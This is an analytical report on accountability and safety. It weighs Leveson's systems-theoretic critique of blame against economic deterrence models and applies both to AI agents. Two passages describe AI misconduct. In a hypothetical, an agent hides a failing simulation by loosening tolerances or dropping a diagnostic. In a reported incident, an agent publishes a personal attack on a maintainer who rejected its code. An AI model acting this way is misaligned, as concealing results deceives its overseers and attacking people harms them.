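# Whether the ability to punish a controller makes a system safer

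## What a controller is and what punishing one could change

In safety engineering, a controller is whatever issues the commands that keep a process within safe limits. Pilots, nurses and plant managers are controllers, and so are autopilots and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Other people can punish a human controller who causes harm. A regulator can take away a pilot's licence, a hospital can dismiss a nurse, and a court can send a plant manager to prison. Nobody can do these things to an AI agent, or at least not in a way that clearly leaves it worse off.

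Whether that matters for safety depends on an older disagreement about punishing people. Many lawyers and economists hold that the prospect of a penalty makes people careful, while many safety engineers hold that blaming the person at the controls does little to prevent another accident and may make one more likely.

### Inside a controller

A household thermostat is about the simplest controller there is. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses it to illustrate part of a general account of control. Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics at MIT, and her book treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. Any controller, on this account, needs four things:

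- A goal. For the thermostat this is the temperature on the dial.
- A model of the process. The thermostat's model holds little more than the current temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how the one approaches the other.
- A control action, meaning some way to affect the process. The thermostat can start and stop a heating element.
- Feedback. A sensor measures the room and updates the model, and when the room reaches the set temperature the thermostat turns the heating off.

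A human controller has the same parts under other names. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard-finding method, notes that engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. The handbook uses "control algorithm" for the rule that selects the next command. For a person, that rule is an operating procedure or a decision-making habit.

Control can fail even when nothing has broken and nobody has been careless. The software that ran the descent engines of NASA's Mars Polar Lander processed sensor noise as a touchdown signal and shut the engines off too early. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing the car deck doors were shut. In both cases, which Leveson uses, the controller had a wrong model of the situation and gave a command that would have suited the situation if the model had been right.

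A penalty might conceivably have led a captain to ask about the doors, but it could not have repaired the lander's sensor. If a sanction changes anything inside a controller, it probably acts on the goal. People at work want other things besides safety, such as finishing on time or pleasing a supervisor, and a sanction gives them a further reason to weigh the safe choice more heavily. A thermostat has no competing wishes, so a fine could not affect it in this way. A sanction may also give people a reason to look for feedback that the system does not supply.

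### Who controls the controller

Most controllers are themselves controlled by other controllers. The safety control structure is the hierarchy of controllers that together enforce the safety limits. In Leveson's general version for a regulated American industry such as air transport, legislatures are at the top. Below them are regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts, then company management, then the managers of particular projects and operations, then human operators, then automated controllers, and at the bottom the physical process. Commands go down as laws, standards, budgets and work instructions, and feedback comes up as audits, incident reports and whistleblower complaints.

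Drinking water in Ontario is one of her worked examples. The local utility adds chlorine and measures how much remains in the water. The provincial government sets up regulators and checks that they do their work, and the federal government is responsible for a working public health system across the country. Each level needs a model of what it controls, though the models get coarser at higher levels. For example, the manager of an oil refinery has to know the state of its safety equipment, whereas the head of the company needs a rougher picture of all the refineries.

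Leveson's diagram includes legal penalties among the things that pass down from regulators and courts to company management, even though she is a leading critic of blame. She observes that people tend to turn to the legal system where there is no regulator and the public has no other way to make management care about safety. These penalties fall on the company, however, and not on the operator at the controls.

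A control structure shows who can send instructions to whom, whether or not anyone obeys them. Leveson and Thomas explain that the arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew means only that the designers have provided a way to send instructions. The crew may not receive an instruction, or may ignore it. The diagram therefore does not show why a pilot follows the tower's instructions. Possible reasons include training, professional pride and the fear of losing a licence.

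An AI agent sits in the middle of such a hierarchy, as aircraft automation already did. The automation commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew, so it is both a controller and a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI, using Leveson's accident model (STAMP) and its associated hazard analysis (STPA). An AI system can be a controller, a controlled process or both, and there may be layers of management, executives, regulators and law above it. The paper adds that a human controller may be much slower than the AI below, so commands that arrive late or last too long are a particular worry.

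*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a laboratory that asks an agent to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent reads the error output, changes the configuration and submits the job again. Its goal is a run that finishes, and it could get one by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that shows the physics going wrong. Either change would hide from the scientists what they most need to know. A human scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. When the agent does it, the people around it investigate and alter the deployment. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry, meaning that the agent selects the action but only people and organizations bear the consequences.

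### Sanction, blame, accountability, sanctionability

The phrase "holding someone responsible" covers several different things, and the argument about AI agents goes wrong quickly if they run together.

A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an actor for something the actor did, such as a fine, dismissal, the loss of a licence or prison. Blame is the judgment that an actor was at fault for a loss, and Leveson classes it as a legal or moral concept rather than an engineering one. An actor can be blamed without being sanctioned. For example, an inquiry may find that a nurse was at fault for a wrong dose, and the hospital may take no action against the nurse. A sanction can also fall on someone other than the actor most at fault. Leveson points out that decisions about who must pay damages may depend partly on who can afford to pay, or on a wish to discourage an industry from some practice.

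*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition of accountability, which comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor "may face consequences". The word "may" leaves room for responses other than punishment, such as retraining or a new procedure. Leveson, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, goes further and describes accountability as responsibility for finding solutions to the design problems behind a mistake.

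DeBardeleben uses "accountability" in a stronger sense, to mean what makes a person's future depend on their present decisions. On this view, an AI system lacks accountability because it has no career or standing to lose. In this report's terms, that is a claim about sanctionability. An actor is sanctionable if someone can impose a sanction on it and the sanction makes a difference to it.

Sanctionability requires that an actor can be held legally liable and that the penalty can change its conduct, and an actor can meet one condition without the other. A court can fine a shell company with an empty bank account, but the fine will change nothing. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed a professor of computer science who compared AI to a dog that bites, where the victim sues the owner. The comparison is a sensible guide to whom to sue. But a dog does learn from unpleasant consequences, so the fact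 that it can't be sued doesn't mean its conduct can't be changed.

Nguyen and colleagues believe that AI systems fail on both counts. They coded 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals for conditions that put accountability out of reach, including sanction incapacity. An AI system is not a legal person that a court could fine or imprison, or a being that could bear blame. They also found eight passages in the interviews, and none in the papers, that asserted that an actor is beyond sanction without giving a reason. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". They consider it a matter of logic that a sanction cannot affect an actor that is unable to understand or experience consequences. That inference is valid, but applying it to AI systems depends on the premise that they lack these abilities. Interviews can establish that professionals take this premise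 for granted, but not how a given AI agent behaves when it has been told that a penalty will follow.

Operators can switch off an AI agent, retrain its model or take away its tools. DeBardeleben counts all of these as engineering feedback because none of them gives the acting system a stake in what happens next. People likewise throw out a faulty thermostat without blaming it. Removal, meaning taking an unsafe controller out of its role, prevents that controller's next error even if nobody learns a lesson. With people, the same act often both punishes and removes. Revoking a pilot's licence takes away the pilot's living and keeps the pilot out of the cockpit, so an observer who sees flights become safer afterwards cannot easily tell whether the punishment or the removal was responsible.

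Sometimes the only visible actor is one that nobody can sanction. Nguyen and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of them. That maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent used an identity that passed for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Presumably that person could have been sanctioned, but only once someone had identified them.

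### Five ways a sanction could affect safety

Suppose a controller has caused a loss, and someone imposes a sanction or is likely to. Safety could change in any of these ways:

1. The sanction may change how people explain the accident. An inquiry in search of someone to punish may stop once it has found that person, before it reaches the design faults that will cause the next accident.
2. It may change how carefully a controller acts. This is deterrence, a change in conduct that comes from expecting a sanction. The change could be extra care, or it could be a defensive habit that protects the controller and nobody else.
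3. It may remove an unsafe controller from the role.
4. It may change what people report. Those who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about errors and near misses from which others could have learned.
5. It may move those who design or employ the controller. A company that has paid a large fine may spend money on better sensors, training or supervision.

These effects can oppose each other in a single case. Dismissing a nurse may make the other nurses on the ward more careful but also less willing to admit a mistake, and the net effect on patients can't be determined by reasoning alone.

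These five effects also differ in what they require of the controller. Only the effect on carefulness needs a controller that can itself be punished. A hospital can withdraw an AI agent that cannot be deterred, and a regulator can fine the company that deployed it. Investigators can blame the AI and look no further, as readily as they can with a nurse. The staff who supervise the agent may hide its errors because they fear for their own jobs. So an AI agent's immunity to punishment would directly remove only the effect on carefulness, and the other four depend largely on the people around the agent.

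### Two answers

DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent's immunity to punishment weakens safety. Human operators know before they act that they may face personal consequences for a bad decision, and this pressure is part of why it is reasonable to give them authority. Alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, can improve how an agent acts, and liability can discipline the organization that deploys it, but neither puts the same pressure on the agent when it selects an action. Liability also takes effect only after the damage, unless the organization has already turned it into concrete controls. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair. The paper does not measure how much of human operators' good conduct the pressure explains, so the size of the loss in safety is unknown.

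The rival answer is that immunity matters only for justice after harm. It extends the engineers' position to AI agents. In a more recent paper, *Safety-III*, Leveson holds that hazards come from inadequate control, that there is no such thing as a root cause, and that an investigation should ask why the safety control structure did not prevent the loss. On this view, the agent that drops the diagnostic is a controller with a badly chosen goal and too much authority. Its owners can correct both, and being able to punish the agent would not help them. The victims might still have a serious desire for somebody to answer for what happened, but satisfying it would not make the next simulation run safer. DeBardeleben considers a related objection, that nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to answer for itself because the people and firms behind it do, and calls it partly right.

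In practice, the two answers lead to many of the same precautions. DeBardeleben's list includes narrow permissions, independent approval for sensitive actions, permanent logs and a way to undo mistakes, and a systems engineer would object to none of these. The answers differ on whether a controller that could lose its livelihood would act more safely than one with nothing to lose, if both worked in the same control structure with the same goal, process model, powers and feedback. If it would, immunity makes the system less safe, and whoever deploys an AI agent has to compensate with additional controls. If the two would act alike, immunity doesn't change the accident rate, and the objection to it is about justice. Nobody can run that comparison cleanly, but drivers, doctors and factory managers do similar work under very different threats of punishment, and researchers have measured the outcomes.

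## Leveson's case against blame as an explanation of accidents

Leveson makes the engineers' case against blame in the second chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*. She lists seven assumptions behind traditional safety engineering and proposes a replacement for each. The last assumption is that investigators have to assign blame to learn from an accident, and her replacement begins, "Blame is the enemy of safety." Most of the chapter supports the claim that investigators who are looking for a culprit will explain the accident poorly, which is narrower than the claim that punishment does no good.

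### Where an investigation stops

Investigators commonly explain an accident as a chain of events, starting from the loss and working backwards. Every event has earlier events behind it, so the chain has no natural stopping point. Investigators call the event where they stop the root cause. Leveson says they may stop at an event because it is of a familiar kind, because it departs from a written rule, or because it is the first one that anybody knows how to correct. They may also stop because the evidence runs out or because earlier events might embarrass the organization or its contractors.

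The person at the controls meets nearly all of these conditions. Leveson adopts the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's point that it is hard to trace a cause backwards "through" a human being. Operators also routinely depart from written procedures to save time, even in nuclear power plants, and almost always without trouble, so an investigator who looks for a violation after an accident will usually find one. This is partly why Leveson distrusts the common claim that pilot error causes 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents.

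In 1994 American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official investigators noted that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the correct radio frequency for the area, but did not pursue the point. According to an independent account, the pilots were following an order, because the American commander of the operation had made an exception for helicopters to reduce a different hazard.

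Where people stop looking for causes also depends on who they are. Leveson cites studies in which senior staff tended to blame workers for accidents and junior staff tended to blame the organization. In one study, workers who liked their jobs mostly cited personal causes, while dissatisfied workers more often held the enterprise responsible. Investigators mainly attribute near misses to technical deviations, but they more often attribute similar events to operator error when somebody has suffered a loss. The raw reports can also be skewed, for instance when people get immunity for reporting a violation. Leveson gives the direction of these biases but not their size.

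Ending an accident investigation at the wrong cause can lead to deaths later. In June 1972, a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, damaging the control cables. The pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door and set about preventing handlers from forcing doors shut. But a handler could close the door improperly and still see the outside handle in the right position, and the cockpit warning system could fail. In March 1974, the door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

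The case fits Leveson's argument, though not perfectly. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended design changes after Windsor, so the better explanation was available. The manufacturer rejected it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not order modifications until after the second accident. An accurate explanation of the first accident would have saved the passengers in the second only if somebody had made the company act on it.

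### Bhopal, told twice

In December 1984, a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of highly toxic methyl isocyanate. By conservative estimates, it killed 2,000 people, permanently disabled 10,000 and injured 200,000. Leveson uses the accident to show how much an investigator misses by stopping early.

A fairly new worker was assigned to wash out some clogged pipes. He closed the valves between the pipes and the methyl isocyanate storage tanks because the chemical gives off a great deal of heat when it meets water. The valves leaked, and nobody had inserted the slip blind, a safety disk that backs them up. Water reached a tank, its contents exploded, a relief valve opened, and the wind carried the gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Both the Indian government and Union Carbide blamed the worker, although the company's lawyers argued that it was sabotage rather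 than a mistake. If the explanation ends with him, the obvious remedies are to discipline him and to tell other workers to be more careful.

The longer version begins by asking why nothing else in the plant prevented the disaster:

| Safeguard | Condition at the time | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip blind | Missing | The maintenance sheet did not mention it. The man responsible had not come to work, and the company no longer replaced absent staff. |
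| Supervisor on the second shift | No such post | Managers had abolished it to cut costs. |
| Refrigeration of the tank | Off, with the chemical at nearly 20°C; the manual allowed 5°C at most | Managers were saving money. |
| Temperature alarm | Set at 20°C, up from 11°C | Managers had adjusted it to suit the warmer tank. |
| Scrubber to neutralize gas | Out of service | The design could only handle small releases. The gas came out at nearly two and a half times the design pressure. |
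| Flare tower to burn gas off | Out of service | It was far too small for the roughly 40 tons that escaped. |
| Water curtain | Reached 40 to 50 feet; the gas escaped at 108 feet | Auditors had recommended a stronger one two years earlier. |
| Warning siren | Silent for two hours after detection, then on for five minutes | Company policy was to switch it off after five minutes. It sounded 20 to 30 times a week, so people could not recognize a real alert. |

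Many of these reasons stem from financial pressure. Demand for the chemical had dropped after 1981, the plant was running at less than half its capacity, and Union Carbide was pressing the Indian managers to reduce losses without telling them how. They halved the maintenance and operating staff. Union Carbide's auditors had reported leaking valves and cleaning without slip blinds, but nobody made sure the plant corrected either problem. A year before the accident, the chemical engineer in charge of the unit resigned over falling safety standards, and an electrical engineer replaced him.

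Safeguards are more likely to fail together when their failures share a common cause. Suppose each of five safeguards is out of service one day in ten. If the outages are unrelated, all five will coincide on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If a single round of budget cuts disables all five, they will be out together every day until someone restores them. An analyst who assumes the failures are independent will call the resulting accident a freak coincidence.

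Leveson concludes that the worker was "only a minor and somewhat irrelevant player" and that something else would have set off the accident if he had not. A similar leak the year before, which did not become a catastrophe, makes this plausible. But the longer version doesn't entirely clear him, because he reportedly knew that the valves leaked and did not check whether anyone had isolated the pipe, saying that was not his job. Asking "why" also leads from a new worker with little information to managers who had the operating manual and an audit report, so it does not make fault disappear.

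### Learning from accidents and changing behaviour

Leveson's objections to blame and to punishment address separate assumptions in her list and need separate evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

Number seven is about what investigators learn. Leveson considers blame "a legal or moral" concept because courts have to decide who pays for a loss, so they pick out one or a few of the many things that contributed to it. Engineers don't need to do this, and they usually have no objective way to rank the contributions. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, which teach her method of accident analysis, include the line "Blame is for the courts." Leveson also reviewed a set of aerospace accidents involving software. Most of the official reports ended once the investigators had blamed somebody, usually the operators, and did not explain why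 the operators had made their errors.

Dropping blame does not by itself explain an accident, as a hospital case in *Safety-III* shows. A nurse failed to give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and the omission had done no harm, but this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told her. The doctor was unsure whose task it was, the usual handover conversation did not cover it, and the electronic record did not assign it to anyone. The hospital had the same failure three times before investigators analysed it with Leveson's method. Forgiving the nurse after the first failure would have left the handover unchanged. Leveson herself says that people must change how they investigate as well as decline to blame.

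Court cases can occasionally broaden the explanation of an accident beyond the operator's errors. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had typed "R" into the flight computer because the approach chart used that letter for a nearby radio beacon. The computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The Colombian investigators named four causes, all failings of the crew, and listed the computer's logic and naming only as contributory factors. American Airlines, which faced liability for the crash, sued the companies that had supplied parts of the navigation system. A jury found their product defective and assigned 17 percent of the responsibility to one supplier, 8 percent to the other and 75 percent to the airline.

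Leveson considers these percentages arbitrary and useless for prevention, which seems right. She also welcomes the jury's refusal to accept such a simple account of the cause. The airline's exposure to damages gave it a reason to extend the inquiry beyond its own pilots. She adds that the case seems to have had little effect on how investigators later treated pilot error, so it is an exception to her seventh assumption, and probably a rare one.

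The fourth assumption Leveson replaces is that operators cause most accidents, and that rewarding safe behaviour and punishing unsafe behaviour will significantly reduce accidents. In its place she claims that operators' behaviour is a product of their environment. She argues that changing the environment will be "much more effective" than reward and punishment, and that without such a change nobody can reduce human error for long. This assumption bears directly on deterrence. The one about blame does not, because a judge could agree that an inquiry should never look for a culprit and still believe that fines make factory managers careful.

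Leveson cites accidents during the coupling of railway cars, which killed 16,000 American railroad workers and crippled 170,000 between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed negligence and said they could only tell the workers to take more care. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, and three years later *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had fallen by 35 percent. Workers who stepped between moving cars already risked losing an arm or their life. Since that risk did not make the work safe, the threat of a fine would probably have added little.

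But Congress changed the workers' environment by compelling their employers to buy the couplers. Engineers had shown about twenty years earlier that automatic coupling was practical, yet the railroads had not adopted it. Doing so eventually cost around 50 million dollars. The episode is therefore evidence against relying on the fears of the person at the controls, and if anything it supports putting pressure on those above.

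Leveson also doubts punishment because of how skilled operators learn. They have to update their mental models as a plant changes, and they do this partly by experiment, occasionally crossing the limits of safe operation to find out where those limits are. If an employer punished every crossing, operators might understand the plant less well. The argument is plausible, but neither it nor the railway example measures the effect of punishment. The chapter contains no study that compares penalties with redesign for the same task, and Leveson claims only that redesign works better, so penalties may still have some effect.

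### Explanation and incentive

A finding of fault can give people a good incentive to prevent the next accident even if it explains the last one poorly. Suppose a rule fined the manufacturer whenever a cargo door opened in flight, whoever had closed it. The fine would not explain the Windsor accident, but it would give the company a strong reason to find out why its doors came open rather than settle for blaming the baggage handler.

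One of Leveson's arguments leaves room for such a rule. She agrees with William Haddon, an injury researcher, that people should choose safety measures that are feasible and will prevent the most harm, rather than choose them by ranking the causes of past accidents. Whether a sanction passes that test depends on evidence that it will reduce future losses at a reasonable cost, not on whether it falls on the party that contributed most to the accident.

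She also takes incentives seriously when they push people towards danger. She adopts Rasmussen's view that most decisions make sense given the budget pressures and short-term incentives people face. *Safety-III* describes how doctors and nurses in outpatient surgery often waive checklists and other safety controls to treat more patients. The environment Leveson wants to change already includes what people stand to gain or lose, and if rewards for speed can make people less careful, penalties for carelessness could presumably make them more careful.

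In the same paper, Leveson credits incentives with some success. She cites a 2014 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services on progress since 1999, when the Institute of Medicine published a well-known study of medical error. She attributes the significant improvements to redesigning the structure of the healthcare system, including its incentives, payment structures and information sharing, rather than to narrow fixes. She gives no figures and does not separate the effect of payments from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the incentives contributed. They probably acted on hospitals more than on individual nurses, but a payment rule that costs a hospital money when patients are harmed works much like a fine.

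Badly designed incentives can backfire. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People reported fewer incidents, minor incidents went uninvestigated, and serious accidents increased. She recommends encouraging reporting instead, which still influences what people have reason to do.

The case for a sanction is clearest when safety conflicts with something else that people want. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that safety will not always win such conflicts unless safeguards require it. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline, while management maintained that safety came first. A credible penalty might be one such safeguard, although the paper does not propose it. At Bhopal, the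 operating manual required refrigeration whenever the chemical was in the tanks, but the managers turned the unit off anyway. They did not need better information about the temperature, but an inspector with the power to fine them might have changed their decision. Nobody can know whether that threat would have outweighed the pressure to cut losses.

Leveson's theory can describe such an inspector without any new concepts. A penalty is a control action like any other, and a regulator needs the same four things as a thermostat. Her four kinds of inadequate control apply as well:

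- The regulator may impose a harmful penalty, such as one that teaches staff to hide leaks.
- It may fail to impose one that safety requires.
- It may act at the wrong time, typically after people have died.
- It may stop enforcing too soon or carry on for too long.

A regulator needs an accurate model of the company it controls, and accident investigations are a main source of that model. If investigators blame the baggage handler and look no further, a regulator who relies on them will punish baggage handlers and leave the door as it is. A poor explanation is likely to lead to a misdirected sanction, unless the penalty follows from the harm itself and requires no finding about who erred.

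### The same questions for people and software

Leveson's method of accident analysis is called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include an example by Paul Nelson, a pilot at the regional airline Comair. In 2006 the crew of Comair flight 5191, at Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft. Nelson asks what safety responsibilities each controller had, from the crew up to the FAA, which of its actions were unsafe, what was wrong with its model of the situation, and what in the context made its actions seem reasonable.

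An investigator looking for fault could have stopped at the crew, who had chatted for 40 seconds when the rules forbade it and had not checked their compass heading against the runway. Nelson also looks at the circumstances. The crew believed they were on the right runway, it was dark, and their airport chart did not show the changes that construction had made to the taxi route. Comair had no set procedure for checking the runway by compass. The only air traffic controller on duty was short of sleep and doing two jobs. The company that published the charts believed that its software always alerted staff to new airport data. None of the questions is about penalties. The pilots' own lives depended on the choice of runway, so they already had as much reason to get it right as any penalty could have given them.

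Leveson analyses software in much the same way as people. In *Safety-III*, she names three things that any controller, whether an operator, a manager, software or a social structure, needs in order to recover from a hazard: a way to notice that something has gone wrong, accurate information while there is still time to use it, and some means of intervening. Her classification of control flaws adds one item for people, the context that shapes their behaviour, and a threat of punishment could enter the analysis there. But the analysis has no separate item for whether a controller can be punished, so it is the same for a controller that could lose its licence as for one that has nothing to lose.

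Leveson's argument is right about one large class of accidents, those in which a controller acts on a false belief. The repair, such as better feedback, a clearer display or an extra check, is the same whether or not the controller could have been punished. Having nobody to punish may even help investigators. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people died, and the service blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Some engineers had argued since the 1950s that safety was a matter of design, but the Air Force did not take them seriously until its new ballistic missiles, which had no pilots to blame, began to explode. Leveson suggests that autonomous aircraft and other automated systems may force a similar change of attitude, though this will happen only if investigators don't stop at "the AI got it wrong" as they once stopped at pilot error.

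Leaving out blame looks more like an omission when an accident comes from a knowing trade-off. The slides' instruction to assume that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job" is a sensible guard against hindsight, and it suits the Comair crew and the nurse. It suits the managers at Bhopal less well. They may have meant no harm, but they knew that they were running the tank too warm, and their reasons were the kind that a penalty is meant to outweigh. An analyst can record the cost pressure as context, but nothing in the method prompts the analyst to ask whether anyone faced a penalty for the decision, or whether a larger one would have changed it.

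Accident investigation is also a poor way to find out how much this matters, because it covers only cases in which any threat of punishment has already failed. If a plant manager keeps the refrigeration running because he is afraid of an inspector, there is no accident to investigate.

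## How the threat of a sanction is supposed to produce care

Economists who study law assume that a plant manager who fears an inspector compares the cost of a precaution, such as keeping the refrigeration running, with what he expects to lose without it. They do not treat him as either careless or conscientious. A penalty raises the loss he expects if he skips the precaution.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the idea its standard form. Gary Becker was then an economist at Columbia University, and he meant his account to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. If Y is what the offence brings in, q the chance of conviction and s the punishment expressed in money, the expected benefit is

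q·U(Y − s) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values a given sum. Raising either q or s lowers the total, so either should reduce the number of offences. Becker denied that this requires perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. It requires only that people respond to costs and benefits.

### The price of a precaution

Nobody chooses an accident in the way a thief chooses a theft. People choose how much care to take, and chance settles the rest. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the theory that deals with this. Steven Shavell is an economist at Harvard Law School, and in his basic model x is what an actor spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and h is the harm an accident does. Society does best when the cost of care and the expected harm together are as small as possible:

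x + p(x)·h

The actor minimizes a different sum. If an actor who causes harm has a chance q of receiving a sanction s, the actor's own expected cost is

x + q·p(x)·s

The two sums are equal when q·s = h, so the sanction should be h/q. An actor who always gets caught should pay exactly the harm, and one who gets caught half the time should pay double. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their case for damages above the harm on this reasoning. They argue that courts should ordinarily award such damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's example is a firm that dumps toxic waste at night.

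Suppose an accident at a plant would do 1,000,000 of harm, and a precaution costing 4,000 a year would cut the annual chance of it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls from 10,000 to 5,000. The precaution is what Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls cost-justified, because it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Whether the plant's owner buys it depends on the sanction:

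| What the owner faces | Expected sanction without the precaution | Expected sanction with it | Saving | Worth 4,000 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain sanction of 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| A 50 percent chance of 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | No |
| A 50 percent chance of 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the owner has only 500,000 to lose | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | No |

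The owner buys the precaution only if the chance of a sanction, multiplied by what the owner would actually lose, is at least 800,000.

A sanction can also be too large. Suppose a second precaution does as much good as the first but costs 8,000. It isn't worth buying, because it prevents only 5,000 of expected harm. An owner who is sure to face a sanction of 2,000,000 after an accident will buy it anyway, because it reduces the owner's expected sanctions by 10,000. That money could have been spent on a precaution that prevents more accidents. Shavell warns that such penalties also make people give up useful activities. To set the right sanction, a regulator has to know q, but it can only guess at q if it never hears about some accidents.

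### Paying for harm or paying for fault

The table assumes strict liability, under which an actor who causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which the actor pays only if they took less care than a standard requires.

The negligence rule creates a stronger incentive because an actor who meets the standard owes nothing. Suppose the standard requires the 4,000 precaution and the owner again has a 50 percent chance of a 1,000,000 sanction. Taking the precaution now reduces expected sanctions from 5,000 to zero, rather than to 2,500, so the owner takes it. The owner with only 500,000 to lose still doesn't, because it would save just 2,500.

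This stronger incentive requires the court to know more. Under strict liability, it only has to establish that the actor caused the harm and how much harm there was. Under the negligence rule, it must also work out how much care the actor took and how much was appropriate, and a poor explanation of the accident can mislead it on both. Courts also can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Shavell points out that strict liability gives drivers a reason to check it, while the negligence rule may not. When courts make errors, people tend to take more care than the standard requires, to avoid being wrongly found negligent. This is probably the closest the theory comes to describing the defensive habits that doctors are often accused of.

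### What an actor can lose

The last row of the table is an example of what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. As Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He proves that, under strict liability, actors whose assets are low enough take no care, and that above this level care rises with assets. Under the negligence rule, poor actors behave the same way, but they switch to full care before their assets match the harm. In another of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it could never lose more than it owns.

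For the person at the controls, the gap is usually much wider. A plant operator might lose future earnings worth 1,000,000 by being dismissed and barred from the trade. If the operator's error could do 500,000,000 of harm, the largest available sanction is one five-hundredth of what the model requires, even if the operator is certain to be caught. So a sanction on an individual falls furthest short in the accidents that people most want to prevent. It may still be enough to induce easy precautions, such as reading a gauge twice, but it won't be enough for ones that are very burdensome to the operator.

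The limit on what people can lose affects the old argument over whether to catch more offenders or punish them harder. In theory, doubling q and doubling s have the same effect on expected cost. Becker shows that if fines cost society nothing, the cheapest policy is to catch hardly anyone and fine those few enormously. However, an owner with 1,000,000 will ignore an increase in the fine from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, but will buy the precaution if the chance of being caught rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally find certainty of punishment more effective than severity, and says that none of the prominent theories explains why. The limit might partly explain this, though it can't account for offenders who are nowhere near it.

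Shavell reviews several remedies, and each has a drawback:

- Prison gives people with no money something to lose, but it is expensive for society.
- A court can make someone else pay too, typically the employer. An employer with 5,000,000 will buy a precaution that an employee with 500,000 would skip. This works only so far as the employer can control what the employee does.
- The state can require actors to buy full liability insurance. If the insurer can check whether the owner has taken the precaution, it will charge less for a plant that has it, and the owner will have the right incentive. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the owner saves 4,000 by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance then leads to no care at all.
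- A regulator can order the precaution directly, provided it knows which one to order.

In his later survey, Shavell adds a tax on the risk of harm. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for $1 million of harm, but if the chance of that harm is 1 percent, it could pay a $10,000 tax in advance.

### When a penalty pulls effort the wrong way

So far we have treated care as a single quantity, but real jobs consist of many tasks, and an employer can observe some of them much better than others. Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal, such as an employer, can influence an agent, such as an employee, whose effort the principal can't fully see. "Agent" here doesn't refer to software.

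*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why a strong incentive can do damage. In its model, an agent divides attention between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus an amount that depends on measured performance. Up to some point, the agent is content to work for the fixed wage alone and will split the effort however the employer asks. If one task is essential but impossible to measure, and the employer starts paying extra for the other, the agent gains by moving attention to the task that earns extra until none is left for the essential one. The employer does better to pay only the fixed wage.

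Builders often finish home renovations late, and lateness is easy to measure, yet the contracts seldom contain a clause about it. One explanation is that a homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or good advice, and a builder with a deadline to meet would skimp on both. Commercial contracts do have such clauses, perhaps because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

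The paper is about pay, but its argument is the same if a deduction for lateness replaces a bonus for punctuality. If a hospital fines nurses for every missing entry in a patient's record but cannot tell how closely they watch the patient, the records will improve, and the patient may be less safe. The danger to the patient depends on the two tasks competing for the nurse's attention. If keeping the record helps her notice that a patient is getting worse, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that the incentive should be stronger, because rewarding the measured task also encourages the other one.

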